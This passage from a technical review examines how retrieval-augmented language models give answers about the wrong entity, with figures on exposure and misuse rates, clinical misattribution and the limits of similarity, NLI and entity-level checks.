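One type of distractor that the researchers had a language model write comes closer. For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", their example gives the birth date of his son, Robert Todd Lincoln. Passages of this type, which discuss a related topic without giving the answer, were the least distracting of the four types. The most distracting were statements that suggested a wrong answer as a possibility. A clear name may therefore protect somewhat against confusion, but many passages on related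 topics contain no candidate answer, which would also make them less misleading.

The finding about selection should also apply to confusable entities. For a question about sodium's melting point, the highest-ranked wrong passage will usually be about another metal's melting point, unless the reranker detects the different name. The loss of 6 to 11 points applies less well to confusable entities because it comes from the most distracting passages of every kind.

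### Reasoning models and long documents

The models in these tests answered at once, whereas many current systems write out a chain of reasoning first. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models that reason in this way. They added either a random document or a "hard negative", a misleading text that a language model had written for that particular question. They removed items in which the added text helped with the answer. These are the scores of four of the models on two sets of questions that require several facts:

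| Model | MultihopRAG: nothing added | Random document | Hard negative | MuSiQue: nothing added | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

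Hard negatives can still mislead reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores without added text, but lost about 50 points on both sets when given a hard negative. The effect varies between models. On MultihopRAG, gpt-oss-120b lost less than 5 points with a hard negative, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with a random document than with a hard negative.

*Lost in the Noise* also reports that accuracy fell as the models' reasoning got longer, and that the models paid more attention to the misleading text when they answered incorrectly. Harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the length may not be what lowers accuracy. Agentic systems, which could use tools such as search, did better than the plain models when no text was added, but worse when it was. The researchers attribute the worse results to agents treating misleading text as reliable and reusing it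 in later steps. For example, an agent looking up a company might base its second query on the wrong company's details.

The hard negatives are general distractors, and the researchers did not separate those about another entity from the rest. A text written to mislead on one specific question may also mislead a model more than anything in a real collection would, particularly if it makes false claims about the right entity. The large losses therefore show that distractors can greatly reduce a reasoning model's performance, but they are a poor estimate of how often it confuses two real companies.

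*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used real documents and found much smaller effects. Its 270 questions were about 85 long documents, such as research papers, product manuals, financial reports and court filings. The prompt contained the right document either alone or with two or four others. These others were either on the same topic but did not contain the answer, or were chosen without regard to topic.

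| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right document only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| With two on the same topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| With two random documents | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| With four on the same topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| With four random documents | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Four documents on the same topic lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 5.6 points, while four random ones lowered it by 1.5. The difference was statistically significant for this model when the researchers combined the results for two and four documents. Gemini-3.5-flash's accuracy hardly changed. Grok-4.3 lost 6.2 points with four documents on the same topic, but also lost 3.7 with random ones.

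Topic may explain even less than these figures suggest, because the prompts with same-topic documents were also longer than those with random ones. Their median character count was about 11% higher with two documents and 6% higher with four. Luo and colleagues ran each test only once. They did not record whether a same-topic document was about the wrong entity, such as another company's annual report, or was more general, such as an article about the industry. They also did not classify the wrong answers, so some of the lost points may be refusals, which the scoring counted as errors.

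The small losses are still encouraging for systems that give the model whole documents, which usually name the company they describe.

### True statements about the wrong entity

The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to the four-condition test. Their 959 questions include 192 about entities that share a name. They took these questions from *AmbigDocs* and made them specific. One asks for the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, at the 2010 census. The right passage gives 2,091. The wrong-entity passage gives 790, which is correct for Adams Township in Coshocton County, Ohio. A third passage falsely gives 790 for the township in Clinton County.

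The false passage serves as a comparison because it leads to the same wrong answer as the wrong-entity passage, but a reader cannot detect its error by checking which township it describes. The table shows how often, on average, the six models chose that answer. It includes only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage. For the rows with two passages, the model also had to answer correctly when given only the right passage.

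| Passages in the prompt | All 959 questions | The 192 questions about shared names |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about the wrong entity, date or place | 29.3% | 73.6% |
| The same, with the right passage | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| False, about the right entity, date and place | 75.4% | 94.7% |
| The same, with the right passage | 21.0% | 29.8% |

For shared names, the wrong answer was about fifteen times as common when the right passage was missing. The models could evidently tell the two townships apart in most cases when they had both passages to compare. When they had only the wrong passage, they seldom used the county to reject it. Finding the right passage is therefore more important than removing every wrong one, at least when each passage clearly identifies its entity.

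The figure of 73.6% needs some care because the models may have had little knowledge of the answers to begin with. Without any passage, they answered only 42 to 73 of the 192 questions about shared names correctly (22% to 38%), and choosing at random among the four substantive options would give 25%. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so they had no real knowledge to counter the passage. A check on 200 questions of all types supports this. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders, the rate for the wrong-entity, wrong-date or wrong-place passage fell from 27.7% to 18.4%.

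For a company's private documents, the higher figure may be more relevant, because the passages are the model's only source of information.

The order of the passages made little difference when both were true. Across all the questions, the models chose the wrong answer 0.5% of the time when the right passage came first and 1.4% when it came second. When the other passage was false, the rates were 3.9% and 38.1%. The false passage contradicted the right one about the same township, and careful reading cannot settle that kind of conflict. The two true passages did not conflict because they were about different townships.

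OLMo-2-13B chose the wrong answer on 72.8% of all questions when it had only the true but inapplicable passage, while the other five models ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%. An average over several models therefore does not reliably show how any one of them performs.

Instructing the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to choose "Insufficient information", cut the overall rate from 29.3% to 15.1%, mainly because they declined to answer far more often. They also gave fewer correct answers when the right passage was present.

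It is hard to say whether a live system would do better or worse than the models in this experiment. Free-text answers might reduce the error, judging by Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B. Longer passages and missing names would probably increase it. The researchers tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and switched off the reasoning mode of those that had one. They used two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only to check the questions. *Lost in the Noise* tested large reasoning models, but with misleading texts of every kind, so its results do not show how well such a model would separate the two Adams Townships.

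## Estimating how often wrong-entity answers occur

Laboratory tests measure how a model behaves with passages that researchers have chosen. A user's risk of getting a wrong-entity answer also depends on how often a real search returns such passages, and most published figures cover only one part of it.

### Exposure, misuse and wrong answers

The exposure rate is the share of questions for which the search returns at least one wrong-entity passage. The misuse rate is the share of those exposed questions for which the generator writes a wrong-entity answer from such a passage. The wrong-entity answer rate is the share of all questions that end in a wrong-entity answer. If the model never takes a neighbour's fact from memory, then

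wrong-entity answer rate = exposure rate × misuse rate

Suppose that a property manager's system receives 1,000 questions about leases, with these invented results.

| Passages the generator receives | Questions | Misuse rate | Wrong-entity answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right lease and a wrong one | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| A wrong lease without the right one | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| No wrong lease | 600 | – | 0 |

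The exposure rate is 40% and the misuse rate is 56/400, or 14%, so the wrong-entity answer rate is 5.6%. The misuse rate is 2% with the right passage and 50% without it, which follows the pattern in Wang and colleagues' results for shared names (4.9% and 73.6%).

Because of this gap, exposure alone is a poor guide to how often users get wrong-entity answers. If the developer removes the wrong leases from half of the 300 prompts that also contain the right one, exposure falls from 40% to 25%, but wrong-entity answers fall only from 56 to 53. If the developer instead improves the search so that it finds the right lease for half of the other 100 questions, exposure stays at 40%, but wrong-entity answers fall from 56 to 32. For the same reason, a search that takes over 95% of its passages from the wrong non-disclosure agreement need not lead to wrong answers 95% of the time.

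### Exposure and misuse in one assistant

*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) measures exposure and misuse separately in an assistant that helps users write messages. The assistant stores facts from earlier messages and retrieves up to six of them. When a user types "the standup with Alex is at", the assistant should supply the time of the meeting with the right Alex.

In one test, two small language models, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, each completed 240 unfinished messages. Every prompt contained the right fact, and 30 of them (12.5%) also contained the same kind of fact about someone else with the same first name. Qwen2 wrote the other person's fact in 3 completions (1.3% of all 240) and Llama in 4 (1.7%), which is 10% and 13% of the 30 prompts that contained it.

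A harder test had 36 messages, and every prompt contained a namesake's value. Qwen2 wrote that value 12 times and Llama 11 times, all on the 12 messages for which the store had no right answer. Deng and Sinchaisri then added a rule that infers which namesake the user means, mainly from the person the user is writing to and the people associated with that person. The rule cut the share of prompts containing a namesake's value from 100% to 33%, but the number of wrong answers did not change, because the assistant still passed on a namesake's fact whenever it had no right one. The samples and models are small, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

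The researchers also measured exposure in LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations. They put ten conversations into one store, and three had a speaker called John. For 54.3% of the 186 questions from those three conversations, the prompt contained a fact from another John's conversation. A filter that keeps only facts involving the named speaker reduced this to 30.1%. The filter probably could not reduce it further because the store identifies all three men only as "john".

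These percentages count any fact from the other conversation, even one that no model would mistake for an answer, so they are a looser measure than the 12.5% in the message test. They also depend on which questions are included, since the same 101 prompts are 54.3% of the 186 questions but only 18.8% of all 537 questions in the test.

The filter did not reduce the number of right answers found in LoCoMo, where the questions are about the speakers. But in the message test, retrieval with the filter found only 2.0% of the relevant facts about people other than the recipient, compared with 98.5% without it.

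Deng and Sinchaisri also tried an abstention gate, which withholds all stored facts unless the best match clearly stands out from the other candidates. On LoCoMo, the gate withheld the facts for 95.0% of the questions that the store could not answer, but also for 73.9% of those it could. With the gate, the prompt contained the answer to only 9.9% of the answerable questions, down from 22.0%. Such a gate would probably lower the rate of wrong-entity answers but also prevent many correct ones.

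### Deceptive grounding in clinical answers

The most direct estimate for a working system comes from medicine. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) use the title phrase to describe an answer that presents clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about the drug in the question. For example, a doctor might ask how well drug X treats a disease and get the response rate from a trial of drug Y, with a citation. Because the trial and the citation are real, the answer can pass automatic checks for invented claims, false citations and faithfulness.

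A factorial benchmark tested 13 models, varying several conditions independently to separate their effects. Under the hardest conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across models. These figures are closer to misuse rates than to the rate a user would see, because the benchmark deliberately creates difficult conditions. They still show that the choice of model can change the rate about tenfold.

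Models with additional medical or biomedical training had rates of up to 86.7%, the top of that range. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the error worse, so a hospital cannot assume that a medical model is safer in this respect. Medical training may teach a model which facts tend to hold for a whole class of drugs, leading it to apply a result for one drug to another.

In an ablation, the researchers removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents to see what it contributed. Misattribution disappeared, and all the remaining failures were confabulations, in which the model made up its evidence. This suggests that the misattributed facts had come from the retrieved text and not from the model's memory. It also shows that a model does not necessarily decline to answer when a neighbour's evidence is removed. A developer who tracks only wrong-entity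 answers could see the rate drop to zero while the system still gives doctors false information about drug X.

In a deployed retrieval system, the rate was 7.8% across 740 pairs of a drug and a disease, or about 58 pairs. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.078 × 0.922/740) = 0.019

or about 2 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 5.9% to 9.7%. This assumes that the pairs are independent. If the same drug appears in several pairs, the search may return the same misleading trial each time, and the 740 pairs then contain less information than 740 unrelated ones. If this tripled the variance, for example, the margin would grow to 3.3 points.

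The rate for recently approved drugs was higher, at 13.6%, probably because fewer documents exist about a new drug, so the search fills its results with trials of older drugs for the same disease. The 13.6% figure has a wider margin of error than the overall rate because it covers only some of the pairs.

Caruzzo and colleagues also tested a check of whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Of the answers it flagged, 97.0% were cases of deceptive grounding (precision), and it flagged 98.7% of all such cases (recall). Both figures use human judgements as the reference and are weighted to correct for some answers having been more likely to be selected than others. If 58 of 740 answers were true cases, a check this accurate would find about 57 of them and raise about two false alarms. Its precision would be lower in a system with fewer true cases, because the number of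 false alarms would stay about the same.

A developer who uses such a check to estimate a rate can correct for its errors:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

If the check flagged 7.8% of answers, the true rate would be 7.8% × 0.970/0.987, or 7.7%. With a check this accurate, sampling error matters far more than the check's own errors.

### How often the right passage is missing

In the lease example, most wrong-entity answers came from questions where the search missed the right lease. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a medical search finds nothing useful. Eighteen medical experts reviewed the 16 passages that the search returned for each of 200 questions, 100 from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Only 21.8% of the passages contained a fact needed for an adequate answer.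 For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did.

Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. GPT-4o's statements were inaccurate 2.9% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 4.8% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 6.0% and 14.7%. The irrelevant passages may not have caused all of the difference, since searches may also fail more often on points that are harder to get right.

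Multiplying the 31% by Wang and colleagues' 73.6%, which gives 23%, does not estimate the share of medical answers that are about the wrong entity. Kim and colleagues' experts judged whether a passage was relevant, not which entity it described. An irrelevant passage may cover the wrong aspect of the right drug, or a disease that nobody would confuse with the one in the question. The 73.6%, however, comes from prompts that always contained a wrong-entity passage.

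In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three commercial retrieval products in August 2026. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, loaded the same documents into every product and asked each question three times. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions to see whether the products would decline to answer.

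| Product | Wrong answers, as a share of all answers given | Share answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0% | 22.2% |
| Google Gemini | 3.0% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The products had similar error rates but differed greatly in how often they answered without support. Google's product gave an answer in 53 of its 54 trials with the 18 questions, and 33 of those answers were right, presumably from memory, while 20 were wrong. Its error rate was 37% on these trials and 2.4% on all the others. On private documents, more of its unsupported answers would probably be wrong.

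Two of the products show whether an answer drew on retrieved sources. Leaving aside the 18 questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Google's did. Some of these could be wrong-entity answers, but Do Rosario and colleagues did not count them separately, so the overall error rate is only an upper limit on the rate of wrong-entity answers in this test. The test collection, with one document for each of 1,000 general questions, also probably contains fewer confusable entities than a folder of leases. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though they published their logs and their product had the lowest main score of the three products.

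### What error breakdowns count

Some organisations sort the errors of a working system into categories, but the categories seldom include wrong entities. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, report on a field test of a Korean financial service. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for problems of any kind, including answers that were too long or used outdated documents. Of these, 434 received a detailed inspection, which confirmed 224 hallucinations. The estimated share of all answers with a hallucination is

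(960/2,265) × (224/434) = 21.9%

if the 434 inspected answers are typical of the 960.

Two of the categories come closest to wrong-entity answers. In 11 cases the system misunderstood a financial term, a category that covers confusion between similar products such as a credit loan and a mortgage loan. In 65 cases, called "false acceptance", the system answered although its passages lacked the necessary evidence. Wrong-entity answers would make up 1.1% of all answers if they included only the 11 term errors, and 7.4% if they also included all 65 false acceptances. The share could be higher still, because some of the 22 errors in numbers may have been correct figures for another product.

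*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which covers AI assistants that answer questions about meetings, has a category that fits better. Of the 1,049 failures it analyses, 168 (16.0%) attributed something to the wrong speaker. The share of all answers with this error depends on how often the assistants fail. If 5% of answers contained one failure each, about 0.8% of all answers would have a wrong-speaker error. If 30% did, the figure would be 4.8%. Wrong-speaker errors made up 10.7% of failures for GPT-5.2-chat and 19.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, but without the number of answers behind each figure we cannot tell which model confused speakers more often.

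In the lease example, the wrong-entity rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose the system declined to answer 200 of the 1,000 questions, and 112 of its 800 answers were wrong, including the 56 wrong-entity answers. Those 56 would be 5.6% of questions, 7% of answers and 50% of errors.

### When a matching value is a coincidence

Automatic counts of wrong-entity answers usually include any wrong answer that matches the correct value for a similar entity. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested how reliable such counts are. The questions asked for three income limits in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Two models each answered all 153 questions twice, without retrieval. Feng counted a match with another state only if the model gave the same value both times.

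| Rule for counting a wrong answer as another state's value | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| It equals another state's value | 37 | 47 |
| It also differs from the asked state's own limits since 2018, under either reporting convention | 10 | 25 |
| It also differs from every other figure in the asked state's data-book rows | 8 | 15 |

The simplest rule gave about two to four times as many apparent mix-ups as the main rule in the second row. For example, Claude gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents. This is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018, so the answer may be out of date. Claude also gave 218% as Indiana's limit for pregnancy coverage. That matches Kentucky's limit and no Indiana value from 2018 to 2025, so Feng counted it as a substitution.

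Coincidences are common because the states' limits take so few values. For each type of limit, the 51 jurisdictions have only 30 to 36 different values. Suppose that a model invents a whole-number percentage from 150 to 249, with every value equally likely, and that other states' limits occupy 30 of those 100 values. Then 30% of the invented answers will match another state's limit. Even the matches that pass Feng's stricter rules may include some of these coincidences.

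The problem is smaller in a retrieval system, because the developer can see which entities were in the prompt. The developer can also estimate how many matches are coincidences by comparing the wrong answers with the values of a similar entity that was not in the prompt. If 20% of wrong answers match the neighbour in the prompt and 4% match the absent entity, then roughly 16% are probably genuine wrong-entity answers. The absent entity should be as similar to the one in the question as the neighbour is, because the values of a less similar entity may be less likely to match by chance.

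### Why no general rate exists

The 7.8% from the deployed clinical system is the best single figure here, but it does not represent retrieval systems in general, because error rates vary greatly between systems even on the same questions and documents. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight combinations of two search methods and four generators on questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil law. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%.

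The retriever's effect also depends on which model writes the answers. On the civil-law questions, replacing BM25 with the dense retriever E5 raised the hallucination rate from 8.3% to 22.0% with GPT-5, but lowered it from 41.1% to 13.7% with the older Mixtral-8x7B. Das and colleagues counted hallucinations of every kind, but wrong-entity answers also depend on the retriever and the model. Other factors are how many confusable entities the collection contains and how readily the system declines to answer.

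Even a single system's rate of deceptive grounding depends on the mix of questions. Suppose that recently approved drugs made up a quarter of the 740 pairs in Caruzzo and colleagues' study. The rate for the other drugs would then be (7.8% − 0.25 × 13.6%)/0.75, or about 5.9%. With the same software and documents, a clinic that asked about recently approved drugs half the time would get deceptive grounding in about 9.7% of its answers.

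Developers therefore have to measure the rate on questions from their own users. If they expect a rate of about 5% and want to know it to within 2 percentage points, they need roughly 460 independently chosen questions (0.05 × 0.95 × (1.96/0.02)²). A test set of only confusable pairs would produce the same number of errors with fewer questions, but its error rate would be higher than the one users experience.

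## Checking answers for wrong-entity errors

Reading several hundred answers by hand gives a good estimate of the error rate, but few developers can do it after every update, so most use automatic checks. These usually assess how similar an answer is to its sources, whether the sources support it, or whether its citations are real. A wrong-entity answer can pass all three. According to Caruzzo and colleagues, no evaluation framework that existed in July 2026 checked whether the cited evidence was about the entity in the question.

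### What the common checks miss

A similarity check embeds the answer and the retrieved passages and accepts the answer if their cosine similarity is high enough. It uses the same kind of vectors that ranked the potassium page so highly. "Sodium melts at 63.7 °C" matches the potassium page in everything except the name, so it will probably score almost as high as a correct answer.

A support check usually relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. As van Dort and Heuss point out, the check shows whether a source could support a claim, not whether the language model took the claim from it. A good NLI model should reject "Sodium melts at 63.7 °C" if the passage gives that figure for potassium by name. But if the passage is only "Its melting point is 63.7 °C", nothing in it contradicts the claim. The check also fails if the answer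 is just "63.7 °C" and the NLI model isn't given the question, because the potassium page supports that figure.

NLI scores are imprecise even for ordinary errors. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared three of them with human ratings of 51 clinical trial summaries. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the ratings, and agreement was lowest for unsupported claims.

A citation check confirms that the cited source exists, so an answer citing the potassium page would pass. The fact may also have come from somewhere other than the cited passage. Dassen et al. (2026), in *FACTUM*, describe models that state a correct fact but cite a different retrieved passage that conflicts with it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to 57% of citations were added to answers the model had produced from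 memory. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that medical answers can mislead patients even when they report their sources accurately.

Other checks use the generator's activations instead of its text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses small classifiers to detect made-up names, dates and citations while the model is writing. Such a classifier may miss a wrong-entity answer such as potassium's melting point, because the value is not made up. *LatentAudit* (2026) presents a monitor for faithfulness with an AUROC of 0.905 to 0.948. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5. On medical questions, the unsupported answers it wrongly accepted tended to share many words with the retrieved text, as wrong-entity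 answers do.

### The semantic illusion study

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well similarity and support scores detect hallucinations. The study, from December 2025, gave each answer the average of three scores:

- 1 minus the answer's highest cosine similarity to any retrieved document
- 1 minus the NLI model's support probability for the least supported sentence
- the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents

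A higher average means the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. Sinha set the threshold for flagging answers by conformal calibration, which uses a collection of known hallucinations. With 595 of them and a target of catching 95%, the threshold is the 30th-lowest score. A new hallucination of the same kind then has about a 95% chance of scoring at or above it. The method gives no guarantee about how many good answers will also be flagged.

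| Test set | Where the errors came from | Hallucinations flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The last column is the false positive rate, which is the share of faithful answers that the detector flags as hallucinations. On HaluEval, hallucinations had an average score of 0.332 and faithful answers 0.302. Catching 95% of the hallucinations required a threshold of 0.060. Every faithful answer scored above that, so the detector flagged them all, a false positive rate of 100%. With a target of 80%, the false positive rate was still 90%.

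The rates for the other two real test sets are less certain. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contain hallucinations, which leaves only about 19 faithful ones. The RAGTruth rate comes from 65 answers labelled faithful. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Some of Sinha's false positives may therefore have been real errors that the original annotators missed.

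GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, did much better than the embedding-based detector on HaluEval when Sinha asked it whether each answer was faithful to its document. It caught only 67% of the hallucinations, but it wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers. At a similar catch rate, the embedding-based detector wrongly flagged about 78% of the faithful answers.

None of this evidence separates wrong-entity answers from other errors. Sinha read 30 examples each from HaluEval and WikiBio and found that 87% of the HaluEval errors were subtle rewordings or inferences, while 73% of the WikiBio errors were invented biographical facts. Sinha did not separately count facts that belonged to another entity.

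The perfect separation on swapped answers in the Natural Questions test is no evidence that similarity scores can detect wrong-entity answers. Each false answer was the answer to a different question on the same topic, but the document stayed the same, as if the sodium page were paired with potassium's melting point. In a typical wrong-entity answer, the retrieved passages include the neighbour's page, which matches the answer well.

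GPT-4o-mini's result may not carry over either, because its prompt contained the document and the response but not the question. If the document is the potassium page and the response is "63.7 °C", "faithful" is the right verdict even if the question asked about another element.

### A claim-by-claim entity check

A check for wrong-entity answers has to establish whom or what each source is about. It can do this in five steps:

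1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense alone.
2. Record the entity that each claim is about.
3. Find the entity that the cited passage is about. If the passage does not name it, take it from the document's title, heading or metadata.
4. Convert both names to a common identifier, so that aliases of one entity match.
5. Compare the identifiers and flag the claim if they differ or if the passage's entity remains unknown.

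For the first step, Yu and colleagues have a language model rewrite each sentence as separate claims, replacing pronouns and keeping negations, quantities and dates. The model does not see the retrieved passages, so they cannot influence how it words the claims. Their system then checks whether the retrieved text supports each claim, but it has no step for identifying a passage's subject. An entity check should also give the language model the user's question. Otherwise, an answer such as "63.7 °C" produces a claim with no subject.

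Suppose a user asks for sodium's melting and boiling points, and the collection stores Princeton's pages as separate sentences. The system answers that sodium melts at 63.7 °C and boils at 892 °C, and cites a different sentence for each figure.

| Step | Melting point | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sodium melts at 63.7 °C | Sodium boils at 892 °C |
| Entity in the claim | Sodium | Sodium |
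| Cited text | "Its melting point is 63.7 C" | "it boils at 892 C" |
| Entity named in the text | None | None |
| Entity in the page's title | Potassium | Sodium |
| Identifiers (atomic numbers) | 11 and 19 | 11 and 11 |
| Result | Flag | Pass |

The check depends on the title. If the indexing program discarded it, the check would return "unknown" for both claims until a developer restored the link between passages and documents. For a table of several elements, the check must use the name in the row instead of the page's title.

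A correct fact can be flagged if the system took 97.8 °C from the sodium page but cited the potassium page by mistake. Searching the other retrieved passages for the same value usually settles this. If one of them gives the value for the right entity, only the citation needs correcting. The model may also misread or invent a figure while citing the correct page. This check doesn't catch that error, so the developer still needs to check that the cited page supports the fact.

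Agentic systems need the check at every search, because an early mix-up can determine which pages the agent reads later. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gives an example in which the task was to find the database number of the heaviest chemical in a selection. The correct answer was 4192. The researchers gave the agent, Tongyi Deep Research, the answer to a closely related question, the chemical's molecular weight of 325.8. The agent identified this as a weight, then searched for a compound with that weight, found a different one, and answered 160966. A check of the final answer alone might miss the error, because it could find a genuine page about compound 160966.

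### Recent entity-level detectors

Several recent detectors examine individual names and numbers instead of whole answers. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, look for evidence for each name, number and noun phrase. For a number, the main part of the support score is

support = 0.25 × text match + 0.25 × embedding similarity + 0.50 × number match

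The text match is 1 if the evidence contains the exact mention. The number match is the count of numbers that the mention and the evidence share, divided by the count of distinct numbers in either. Suppose the evidence for "63.7" is the potassium page's second sentence, which also gives a boiling point, and the embedding similarity is 0.6. The number match is then 1/2, and the support is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.65. Sodium's correct figure would get the same score from the sodium page. If the sodium page is among the passages, it also supports the name "sodium", so every part of the false statement can have evidence even though the whole statement has none.

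The method also tests whether the support survives small changes, such as removing punctuation or the strongest piece of evidence. In the experiments, leaving this test out lowered the average AUROC for one model from 87.6% to 82.0%. The test may not help with confusable entities, however. Potassium's figure still matches after a change of punctuation, and a correct figure that appears on only one page loses its support as easily as a wrong one when that page is removed.

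Jia and colleagues use these scores to train a language model to mark unsupported mentions, and the trained model may learn distinctions that the scores don't capture. Its average AUROC for whole answers was 79.6% to 87.6%, depending on which model they trained. For single entities, which they tested only on RAGTruth, it was 77% to 78%.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to locate an error. The passages give Masherbrum's height as 7,821 metres and Khunyang Chhish's as 7,823, but the answer calls Masherbrum the taller mountain. The detector correctly marks "Masherbrum" as a false answer. It also marks "7821 m", although that height matches the passage and only the comparison was wrong.

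SEVA (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) is a small verification model that compares a claim with a source, explains its verdict and assigns rejected claims to one of six error types. One type is entity substitution, as when a claim says that Samsung released the iPhone. On 1,590 claims from a test set called ClearFacts, SEVA wrongly accepted 25.4% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 35.9% of the supported ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.0. MiniCheck-7B, a larger verifier that gives only a yes or no, scored 81.2.

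Entity substitution seems to be harder to detect than invention. Yuan and colleagues report accuracies of 42% for substitution and 78% for invention when describing how they chose further training examples for a larger version. In one failure they list, the model rejected a claim that a policy would reduce "emissions" because the source mentioned "greenhouse gas output". In another, it accepted a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the photoelectric "effect" where the source had "law". They count this as a missed substitution, though many readers would accept the claim too. They suggest treating mismatches between proper names more strictly than mismatches between descriptive phrases. That would help distinguish Samsung from Apple, but it would not help with a passage that contains no name.

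Uncertainty scores need no source. They rely on a model assigning lower probabilities to words it is making up. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT with 18,785 labelled words and phrases, 15% of them false. With one language model, the best of five scores had an AUROC of 0.78. At its best threshold, it caught 66% of the false items, but only 38% of the items it flagged were false. Larger models rarely did better.

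ChatGPT wrote the biographies without retrieval, so the results do not show how uncertainty scores perform on wrong-entity answers. The scores could well do worse on these, because a model that copies potassium's melting point from a page in its prompt when asked about another element may assign a high probability to every digit.

### Aliases, parent companies and whole classes

The entity check needs a list of names for each entity, because "Na" and "sodium" are the same element and a drug often has a generic name and several brand names. Jia and colleagues only convert names to lower case, remove punctuation and articles, and link each pronoun to the last entity mentioned. These steps would not match "Na" with "sodium". But a looser rule that matches two names whenever one contains all the words of the other would wrongly treat Jeffrey Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle as one person.

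One name can also belong to several entities, as "ACL" does. Looking up such a name in the list must return all the candidates. The check then needs a second detail, such as an address, a company number or a date, to tell them apart. If that detail doesn't identify one candidate, it is safer to label the entity "unknown" than to report a match.

Sometimes the identifiers differ but the evidence still applies.

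| Claim about | Passage about | Does the evidence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary's cyber risks | The whole group's shared computer systems | Yes, if the subsidiary uses those systems |
| A subsidiary's revenue | The whole group's revenue | No |
| Atorvastatin | A property of every statin | Yes |
| Atorvastatin | The average result for all statins | Only as an average for the class |
| Atorvastatin | A trial of simvastatin | No |
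| All statins | A trial of atorvastatin | No |

A check for wrong-entity errors should consider both how the entities are related and what type of fact is involved. Parent companies often report risks without naming the subsidiaries affected, so flagging every difference in entity would reject much of the valid evidence about subsidiaries. But if the check accepted every related entity, it would miss the errors it is meant to find. When the evidence concerns a group or class, the answer should make that clear, for example by attributing a result to statins in general and not to atorvastatin.

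A database of known relationships can help with these decisions. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) combines an NLI model with a knowledge graph, which stores links such as those between drugs and diseases or side effects. This can catch a claim that a drug treats a disease when only a similar drug does. It is less likely to help if both drugs treat the disease and the answer takes the response rate from the wrong trial, because the link between drug and disease is still correct.

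### How rarity affects the flags

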